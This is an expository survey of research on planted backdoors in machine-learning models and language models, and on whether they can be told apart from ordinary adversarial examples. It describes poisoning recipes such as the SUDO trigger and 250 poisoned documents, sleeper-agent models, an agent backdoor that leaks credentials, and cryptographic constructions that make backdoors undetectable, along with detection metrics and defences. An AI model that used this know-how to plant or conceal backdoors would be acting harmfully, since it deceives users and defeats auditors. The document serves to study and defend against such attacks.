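# Whether planted backdoors can be told apart from ordinary adversarial vulnerability

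## What a planted backdoor is, and what could set it apart

A planted backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the payload. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Models that nobody has tampered with can also go wrong on specially made inputs, and some of those inputs act much like a trigger. An auditor who finds a pattern that forces a certain output therefore has to ask whether someone planted the weakness or ordinary training produced it.

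Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a simple example of a planted backdoor in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, added a small red square to a random 1% of them, and changed the labels of those 500 pictures to class 0. A network trained on the altered set learns to associate the square with class 0. Anyone who knows about the square can then add it to a picture of a horse or a ship to make the network label it class 0. The network still classifies pictures without the square much as it would have without the backdoor.

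Language models can acquire a backdoor in the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a few hundred poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens, or word pieces. After 250 such documents, models of every size wrote gibberish when the trigger followed a prompt and normal text when it did not. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

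A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase or fact. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the question, in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. Its attack success rate, the share of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the payload, is close to 1.00. Its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers without the trigger, is about 0.88, the same as it would be without the poisoning. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is the year, and the backdoored model is an agent, a model that operates software tools. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes one extra tool call that leaks credentials.

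### How a backdoor gets in

All these cases rely on poisoned data. The attacker alters some training examples, and someone, perhaps an innocent party, then trains a model on them in the normal way. An attacker who controls nothing else can install only what the model will learn from that training.

Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting weights, and a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and interferes only with the random draws. The trainer draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to an input then flips the sign of every feature the first layer computes, which flips the classification.

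An attacker with access to the finished model can write the behaviour directly into its weights. In another construction, Goldwasser and colleagues add a routine to an existing classifier that checks inputs for a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer. This method needs no training data. Some attacks fall between training and editing. TrojFM, an earlier attack that Khilar cites, tunes only the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens, about 0.00002% of the weights of the language model Llama-3-8B, and reaches attack success rates of 0.935 to 0.983.

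Results on detecting backdoors differ by how the backdoor was planted. The proofs that no efficient test can find certain backdoors assume, as Khilar points out, that the attacker constructs the weights. Khilar recovered triggers from the weights of models fine-tuned on poisoned data, which is a different case, so the results don't contradict each other.

### Adversarial examples, and patterns that work on almost any input

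An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported adversarial examples in ordinary image classifiers and suggested that they are extremely rare among natural images, even though virtually every natural image has one close to it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced adversarial examples to the way networks add up many small contributions. A typical unit multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and sums the results. Raising every value with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowering every value with a negative weight by the same amount, raises the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, changes of 0.01 and weights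 of average size 0.1 raise the sum by about 3. A quick attack based on this idea gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%.

Such an example is easy to tell from a trigger, because the attacker computes it afresh for each input. The distinction is harder to make for patterns that work on nearly every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single faint pattern that would mislead an untampered classifier on most pictures. For each picture in a set, their method finds the smallest addition that pushes it over a class boundary, and it accumulates these additions while keeping the total faint. One resulting pattern changed the label that the network VGG-F gave to 93.7% of the pictures in a separate test set of 50,000. Repeated runs produced quite different patterns for the same network, so a network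 has many of them. The search did not target any class, but most pictures ended up in a few dominant ones.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) added a target label by adjusting a printable sticker to raise the probability of "toaster" across many pictures, positions, sizes and angles. An untampered network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside it. Similar triggers exist for text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used a search to find the words "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the single word "nobody" made it label 99.43% of the pairs that do follow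 as contradictions.

The resemblance to a trigger is exact in one respect. The attack success rate of a pattern t for an output y is

ASR(t, y) = Pr[ f(x with t added) = y ],

where f is the model and x a random ordinary input. Planting makes this number high for a pattern that the attacker picked, by changing f. The searches for the sticker and the phrases make it high by choosing t to suit an f that already exists. Trigger inversion, which tries to recover a planted trigger by optimisation, also looks for a t that makes the number high, and so it can return either sort of pattern.

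A trigger's appearance is also a poor guide to whether it was planted. An adversarial toaster sticker is as conspicuous as a planted red square, and planted phrases range from "Quartz ledger:" to a technical-looking keyword. The adversarial phrase "Zoning tapping fiennes" is gibberish that a simple filter could catch, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) sets out to find phrases that have the same effect and read naturally.

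### Five questions

Work on telling the two apart often treats several questions as one:

1. Did someone tamper with this model?
2. Does this input set off a backdoor?
3. Is this recovered trigger the one that the attacker planted?
4. Which training examples did the attacker poison?
5. Can someone without the attacker's secret exploit the weakness?

The toaster sticker shows that anyone may be able to exploit a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. In the signature construction, by contrast, someone has tampered with the model, but an outsider who watches the attacker use the backdoor, even many times, learns nothing that helps trigger it on a new input. This secrecy is specific to that construction. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that in the version with rigged random draws, observing one backdoored input reveals the secret, because the same added vector works on every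 other input.

Poisoned examples and a working backdoor can also each occur without the other. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the SUDO experiments, reports that 100 poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models. A search of that training data could have found the poisoned documents while tests of the model found no backdoor. When an attacker rigs the random draws instead, the model has a backdoor but the training data contain no poisoned examples.

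An auditor can detect a backdoor as it activates without knowing its trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the year is 2023 and harmfully when it is 2024. They fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on data that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe still identified the inputs that would trigger that behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that instead gives clues about the trigger. When applied to a model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of those phrases produced the payload, so an auditor would have good reason to suspect the model but would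 still lack an input that activates the backdoor.

A working trigger also doesn't have to be the original one. Khilar describes recovering a "trigger-equivalent" token, because fine-tuning on one phrase plausibly makes close variants work too. Attackers can limit this. When Souly and colleagues tested their backdoored models with similar-looking but wrong triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. The number of unintended triggers therefore depends partly on how the attacker trained the model, and if a recovered pattern doesn't match the planted one, that is weak evidence that the model is clean.

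### Planting as a fact about the past

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor by three conditions that don't depend on its origin. The model must do well on ordinary inputs, one fixed transformation must send most inputs of some class to a target label, and a person must still classify the transformed inputs as before. Planted triggers meet these conditions, and so do patterns the researchers found in ordinary downloaded models. They distinguish the two by whether an adversary interfered with the training data or procedure.

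*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless trigger that its makers planted during pretraining. The trigger is a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. Researchers can call it planted because they know how it got there. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has to infer that history from the model's answers and perhaps its weights or training data.

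Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary vulnerability requires an assumption about the trace that planting leaves. Khaddaj and colleagues found that different families of existing defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which each additional training example changes the model's answers most. An attacker can design a backdoor to violate any such assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the correct labels. The hat then worked as a trigger for "cat", although a dataset that nobody had tampered with might also contain cats in hats.

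Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness also requires a clean reference, meaning a model or distribution of models to compare the suspect with. Khilar scored every token by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the weights that act on it, in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so most of the raw score came from the shared base. The trigger word ranked first only after Khilar measured each token's score against the same token's scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. For Goldwasser and colleagues, the reference is whatever the agreed training algorithm returns when run honestly. By that standard, a weakness counts as clean if honest training produces it just as often, however dangerous it is.

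### What a tester can reach, and how to score a test

A tester with black-box access can only give a model inputs and read its outputs. A tester with white-box access can also see the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use the terms this way, but note that other work on backdoors may more typically use them for the attacker's access. Work on adversarial examples does too. For example, Wallace and colleagues needed white-box access to find their phrases, which then also fooled models whose weights they had not used. Many tests need more than the suspect model. Khilar's requires the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, and Khaddaj and colleagues' method requires the training set.

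Attack success rate measures a trigger. A test that looks for backdoors needs other measures, and the commonest are AUROC and distinguishing advantage. AUROC is the chance that the test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distinguishing advantage applies to verdicts:

advantage = | Pr[test flags a backdoored model] − Pr[test flags a clean model] |.

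A test's advantage is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect. A backdoor is undetectable to a given class of tests when no test in that class has more than a very small advantage.

Suppose a scanner, a program that judges whether a model contains a planted backdoor, gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean models the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the scanner flags every score above 0.5, it catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, so its advantage is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 removes the false alarm and doubles the advantage to 2/3, but the AUROC stays the same.

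Either measure depends on which cases are being classified. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for sleeper-agent-style probes. Its cases are inputs to models already known to contain a backdoor, so the figure does not measure how well a probe would separate backdoored models from clean ones. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, define detecting backdoored models and detecting backdoored inputs as two problems and relate them within one statistical framework. They also observe that work on defences almost always reports results only for backdoored models. A scanner that flagged every model would look perfect in such a test.

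Even trials that include clean models may include only a few. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned language models and none of 13 clean ones, so its advantage in that trial was 36/41 − 0, or about 0.88. But a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 trials.

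## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from any efficient test

If one scanner does poorly in a trial on one collection of models, a better scanner might still succeed, but a proof can cover every scanner, including those nobody has written yet. Goldwasser and colleagues used a method from cryptography to prove that any program able to detect certain backdoors could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no program can solve in a reasonable time.

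### The definition

Their definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest one: it takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. Backdoor is the attacker's substitute, which returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Whoever holds the key can reverse the classifier's answer with a small change to the input, of size at most γ.

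The attacker can raise the security parameter, n, to make the key harder to find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test's advantage in distinguishing the models that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The guarantee can be black-box or white-box, depending on the access that the tests have.

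If honest training yields classifiers that err on 5% of ordinary inputs, the attacker's classifiers must do the same, or a simple accuracy check would expose them. For the same reason, inputs that set off the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it does not specify the advantage for a model of any particular size.

### A signature check that queries cannot reveal

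Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simpler one that uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input values into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. An extra circuit beside the original network checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values, and it overrides the network's output only if all n results match the secret string. With 128 groups, the chance that a given input triggers the backdoor is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. The attacker can make any input trigger it by changing the sign of at most one value in each group. The flaw is that anyone who reads the weights can find the secret string and use it.

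A digital signature removes that flaw, because the model contains only a public key, vk, for checking signatures, while the attacker keeps the private key that makes them. The model treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y that names the desired answer, and a stretch σ of n bits with room for a signature. It then computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

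To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, which could be the least significant digits of the numbers in a loan application.

The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Unforgeable signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also requires one-way functions to exist. The construction works with any training algorithm, because the attacker adds the signature-checking circuit after training.

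The guarantee does not cover an auditor who inspects the weights, who may recognise the circuit that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one signature scheme fits into a four-layer network, so the circuit need not make a large model any deeper, but they could not prove that it is hard to tell apart from the rest of the network. Even so, reading the weights does not reveal how to use the backdoor, because no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with the backdoored model's full description.

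Further training may not help either. On inputs without a valid signature, the added circuit always gives the same output, so in most natural versions gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves the circuit unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result by running three copies of a network side by side, with a final unit that takes the majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly cannot change the vote, so the gradient is zero for every training objective and further training leaves the whole network unchanged.

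### Rigging the random numbers

The white-box construction, in which the trainer tampers only with the random draws, applies to random Fourier features, a training method from 2007 that computes m wave-like features of an input,

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The trainer draws every entry of gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and draws bᵢ uniformly from between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the output weights wᵢ, and the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) gives the class.

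A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector s. The trainer then draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ always falls very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π, and

cos(θ + (2k + 1)π) = −cos θ.

For instance, if a feature has ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, its value is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ = 3.5, adding s changes the value to cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. Every feature changes sign in this way, and so does the weighted sum. The proof assumes that no input is so close to the class boundary that the small errors in ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ would matter.

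The rigged vectors lie in thin parallel sheets at right angles to s, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Telling it from a normal distribution without knowing s is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem (CLWE). In CLWE, a solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a normal random vector, and must decide whether z is a random number between 0 and 1 or the fractional part of a constant times ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small error. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that CLWE is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

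Anyone with a detector for this backdoor could use it to solve CLWE. Given a batch of vectors that might be normal or rigged, they could run the rest of the training algorithm on the batch and pass the finished network to the detector. The result would show which kind of vectors they had. The steps after the random draw are identical in the two cases, so the guarantee holds even against a tester who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

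The result covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Training changes the initial random weights in most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that. A client can block the attack by supplying the random numbers, or generating them jointly with the trainer, and demanding proof that the trainer used them. This defense suits a client who is only renting computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the client relies on the trainer to decide how to train the model.

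### Sparse PCA and random ReLU networks

A related construction uses the Sparse PCA problem. A solver receives m random vectors with d entries each. Either all of them come from the standard normal distribution N(0, I), or they come from

N(0, I + θννᵀ),

which has slightly more spread along one hidden direction ν. The vector ν has length 1 and only about d^α non-zero entries, with α below one half. The task is to say which distribution produced the vectors. When m is proportional to d and θ is a constant, this is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. That problem asks whether someone has hidden a group of k mutually connected points in a random network of N points, where k is much smaller than √N.

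The network in this construction averages m features of the form ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and classifies an input as positive if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the gᵢ from the distribution with the hidden direction ν and activates the backdoor by adding λν to an input. This increases the spread of the numbers entering the ReLUs, which raises the average, so the backdoor can push an input only towards the positive class.

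The average of a ReLU applied to a normal variable with standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so an ordinary input of length 1 gives about 0.40. With λ = 3 and θ = 1, the key raises the variance from 1 to about 19 and the average to about 1.74. But multiplying the input by 4, which is also a change of length 3 and needs no key, gives an average of about 1.60 in an honest network, so the key gives its holder little advantage over an outsider. Goldwasser and colleagues offer the construction as a sketch and say they did not try to optimise it.

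### Four claimed differences from adversarial examples

Since an altered input x′ makes the model err, it is itself an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their backdoors nevertheless differ in kind from the adversarial examples that arise in ordinary training, for four reasons:

- A backdoor can give every input an adversarial example even if the honest training algorithm guarantees that there are none.
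- Anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, but a backdoored input requires the secret key.
- A backdoor can enter through the random numbers even when someone verifies that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm.
- A backdoor needs a change of size only about d^ε, where d is the number of input values and ε is a small positive number, whereas natural adversarial examples need about √d.

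The point about random numbers is sound, but it concerns how a weakness got into the model. It doesn't help an auditor who already has a suspicious input and wants to know its origin.

The comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks. In the Fourier construction, the key can have as few as d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)), for any whole number c the attacker chooses. With d = 10,000 and c = 4, the key changes 10 values and has length 6.3, while √d is 100. But √d comes from theorems showing that a random input very probably lies within about that distance of a class boundary. This is only an upper bound, so adversarial examples could be much closer. A small key is also less secure, because its security rests on a lattice problem in d^(1/c) dimensions. In this example there are only 10 dimensions, and any computer can solve a lattice problem that small.

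The claim about the secret key fails for the Fourier construction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation and do not spell out the argument, but a short calculation makes it plausible. For an honestly drawn feature, the correlation between its value at x and its value after a step of length r is

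exp(−2π²r²).

At r = 0.5, the correlation between the old and new features is about 0.007, so a step of length one half in almost any direction gives features practically unrelated to the old ones. The sign of their weighted sum is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, and an outsider who tries a few random steps will usually flip the class. These steps are shorter than the key, which always has length at least 2.

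Undetectability does not prevent an outsider from finding adversarial examples. If the outsider's search works on honest networks, it must work almost as often on backdoored ones, because otherwise the difference in success rate could be used to detect the backdoor. Signatures prevent an outsider from producing signed inputs, but not from using any adversarial examples that the original classifier already had. The key therefore gives its holder a unique power only if outsiders cannot easily find adversarial examples in the honest model.

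### A classifier that only looks robust

Suppose instead that the honest training algorithm Train always returned a classifier with no adversarial examples within distance γ, and that an undetectable backdoor for Train existed. The attacker's classifier would then have an adversarial example within γ of every input, but no efficient test could tell it from the robust one.

This limits any attempt to certify robustness. An efficient certifier must approve honest and backdoored classifiers at almost the same rate, so if it never approves a vulnerable classifier, it must also reject nearly all of the robust ones that Train produces. Without the key, no one could efficiently find adversarial examples in the backdoored classifier. The honest classifier has none, so any efficient search that found one would have detected the backdoor. A model could therefore withstand every practical attack by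 outsiders and still fail on any input that the key holder chose.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the perfectly robust training algorithm as idealised. If such an algorithm existed, their signature construction would fool every certifier that only queries the model. The same doesn't follow for certifiers that read the weights, because the white-box proof concerns Fourier-feature networks, in which outsiders can find adversarial examples. The corollary is a serious obstacle to certification in principle, but these constructions don't provide a real robust training method to which the corollary's white-box form applies.

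### Collisions in a compressing first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor whose key provably gives its holder more power than anyone else has. The key lets its holder produce a collision, which is a pair of distinct inputs with almost identical outputs. The usual adversarial example is the reverse, a small change to the input that greatly changes the output. In a system that compares images by their outputs, a collision could cause a false match.

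The first layer of their network multiplies the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer fills A with independent normal random numbers and never changes them. The dishonest trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a secret string z of n entries, each +1 or −1 at random.
2. For each row, draw a number bᵢ extremely close to zero.
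3. Draw the row aᵢ from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that ⟨aᵢ, z⟩ = bᵢ.

The matrix now sends z almost to zero, so A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax for any input x. The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z and return almost the same output. An outsider who found an equally close collision could subtract one input from the other to get a whole-number vector that A sends almost to zero, and finding such a vector is as hard as standard lattice problems.

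Honest matrices very probably have such vectors too, because there are 2ⁿ possible strings and, at the level of closeness in the main theorem, a random matrix will almost certainly send some of them nearly to zero. The dishonest trainer adds no new kind of weakness but knows one of these strings. Under the dishonest procedure, a matrix with twice as many suitable strings comes up twice as often. But the number of suitable strings varies little from one matrix to another, so honest and dishonest matrices have nearly the same distribution.

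Total variation distance measures that difference, and it equals the largest distinguishing advantage any test can have, however much computing power the test uses. Here it is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues apply only to efficient tests, but they show that the advantage of those tests shrinks much faster, so neither guarantee implies the other.

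The distance cannot be much smaller, because a simple test that adds up the squares of all the entries of A comes close to it. Forcing each row to be almost perpendicular to z lowers the row's expected total by about 1, and so lowers the whole matrix's by about m. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the honest total averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,414, and the dishonest total averages about 999,900. The best cut-off gives an advantage of about 0.03, which is almost useless for judging one model. But an auditor with 800 such models from the same trainer, each with its own key, could average the totals and see a shift of two standard deviations.

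Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as the ratio of two distances between outputs. The numerator is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve with a pair of distinct inputs, and the denominator is the largest distance that the key ever leaves between x and x + z. A backdoor means something only if the ratio exceeds 1. For a network of L layers, they prove that the strength is at least of the order of

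2^(n/m) × α^L / (√(nm) × c^(L−1)).

α is the slope of the network's activation function for negative inputs, and c limits how unevenly a later layer may stretch different directions. The table omits the effects of α and c, as well as constants and small factors.

| Input values n | First-layer outputs m | √(m/n) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
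| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10²⁷ |

The theorem guarantees nothing when 10,000 values are compressed to 1,000, but it leaves a very large margin when they are compressed to 100. Depth reduces the margin quickly. With the common setting α = 0.01, each layer divides the bound by 100, so the strength is about 10⁷ for a ten-layer network and below 1 for a fourteen-layer one. The theorem still covers deep networks if the input is large enough. One corollary allows a depth of n^(1/4) with m = √n, where the strength still grows exponentially with m.

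The first row of the table has the dimensions of a demonstration that Bogdanov and colleagues ran on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers from which a simple classifier could name the garment with about 89% accuracy. Adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output far less than switching to a different picture of an ankle boot did. This shows that the method runs on a network that has learned something useful. At this size, though, the theorem guarantees neither a strength above 1 nor a small distinguishing advantage, and the researchers leave a precise estimate of the distance to later work.

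Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard the key is to find in a single layer with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30. The planted vector gave outputs of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03 to 0.13. However, the planted vector in these experiments was far more extreme than the theorem allows, and in that range honest and dishonest matrices are no longer close in distribution. They report a standard test of normality for one matrix, and it did not detect the difference. They think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they have not proved it.

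Their conditions exclude most networks in ordinary use. The first layer must be random and stay frozen, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The later layers must approximately preserve distances in both directions, so none of them may have fewer outputs than inputs. That rules out a classifier that ends in ten classes, so the demonstration produced lists of numbers instead of labels. The distance requirement also rules out the plain ReLU, because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. The backdoor also differs from a trigger in its effect, since it keeps the output nearly constant while the input changes instead of producing a payload the attacker chose.

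### Obfuscated networks and transformers

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, obtain a stronger guarantee by changing the clean network that the backdoored one is compared with. They assume that an honest developer trains a network and then obfuscates it before release, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The developer translates the network into a circuit of logic gates, scrambles the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation, and translates it back into a network. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which one was scrambled.

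The attacker adds a check to the circuit before scrambling it. The check runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a string twice as long, and compares the result with a stored string. It also requires a valid signature. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the check would never succeed and the circuit would behave exactly like the original. Scrambling would then make the two circuits indistinguishable. The attacker instead stores a string made from a known seed, and no efficient test can tell such a string from a random one.

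The resulting backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access, and seeing it in use doesn't help an outsider produce new backdoored inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had achieved each property in a separate construction, but not both in one. The method works with any training algorithm, as long as the trained model is then obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to language models, using steganography (hiding one message inside another) to conceal the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt.

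They call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use and that the honest models in the proof are unnatural, because they too contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who expected ordinary trained weights and found an obfuscated circuit would have good reason to be suspicious, which is consistent with the theorem.

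Draguns and colleagues (2024) also use cryptographic circuits, which they build into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They aim for a backdoor that is "unelicitable", meaning that a tester cannot trigger it. Such a backdoor can still be detectable. In the signature construction, for example, the circuit may be visible in the weights even though nobody without the key can trigger it. Bogdanov and colleagues list the work among those that, to their knowledge, have no proof of undetectability.

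### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

All these guarantees depend on problems that researchers believe are hard, and AI systems have begun to make progress on some related problems. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic system and that nobody expected them to. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an internal version of its Claude model found. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind two current encryption standards.

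The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose cryptographers had seen the results in advance, described the scope of the findings in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack applies to certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. Its running time grows much more slowly than researchers had thought possible for these problems, but at the sizes in use it needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either type. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

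Both the Fourier and collision constructions rely on the hardness of arbitrary lattices with no special structure, so the new attack does not appear to weaken either proof. There is still some reason for caution. The US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption two days after the papers appeared. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a community news report, cites a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI attribute the warning to separate weaknesses their researchers had found. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

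Such discoveries threaten the signature construction least, because it needs only some one-way function, and an attacker can replace a broken signature scheme with another. The ReLU construction depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random graphs and isn't directly affected by the lattice results. The obfuscation result needs the most, because it requires both secure indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions.

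## Proofs that favour the defender

The cryptographic proofs show that an auditor may be unable to judge a whole model by inspecting it. An auditor who already has a suspicious input faces a different task, because they know where to look. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies that task.

### A game about one input

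Christiano and colleagues define a successful defence through a game involving functions that map an n-bit input to 0 or 1. Both players know which class of functions is permitted, for example all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
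3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the pair.

The defender has white-box access and can request random inputs with the function's outputs on them. The defender wins by accepting the original pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. A class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A confidence of p corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of 2p − 1, measured over pairs of a function and an input.

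The attacker may construct f* in any way, so the game covers edited weights as well as poisoned data. The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is random.

### Why the trigger has to be random

A small class of functions shows what goes wrong without that restriction. Suppose all 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs are equally likely, and the class contains the 1,024 functions that each return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others.

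If the attacker could see x* before choosing either function, it would choose f to be 1 only at x*, and f* to be 1 only at some other random input. The two functions would disagree on only two inputs, about 0.2% of the total. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a function with its single 1 in a random place, and an input unrelated to that place. After a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases are identical, so no method can do better than guessing. The attacker has removed an existing exception instead of inserting a new one, and nothing in the resulting function shows which happened.

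In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f first. The random trigger is then almost always a point where f is 0, and the only permitted function that is 1 there is the one whose single 1 is at the trigger. A defender who rejects whenever the function outputs 1 loses only if the referee's random draw is the point where f is 1, so the defender wins 1,023 times out of 1,024.

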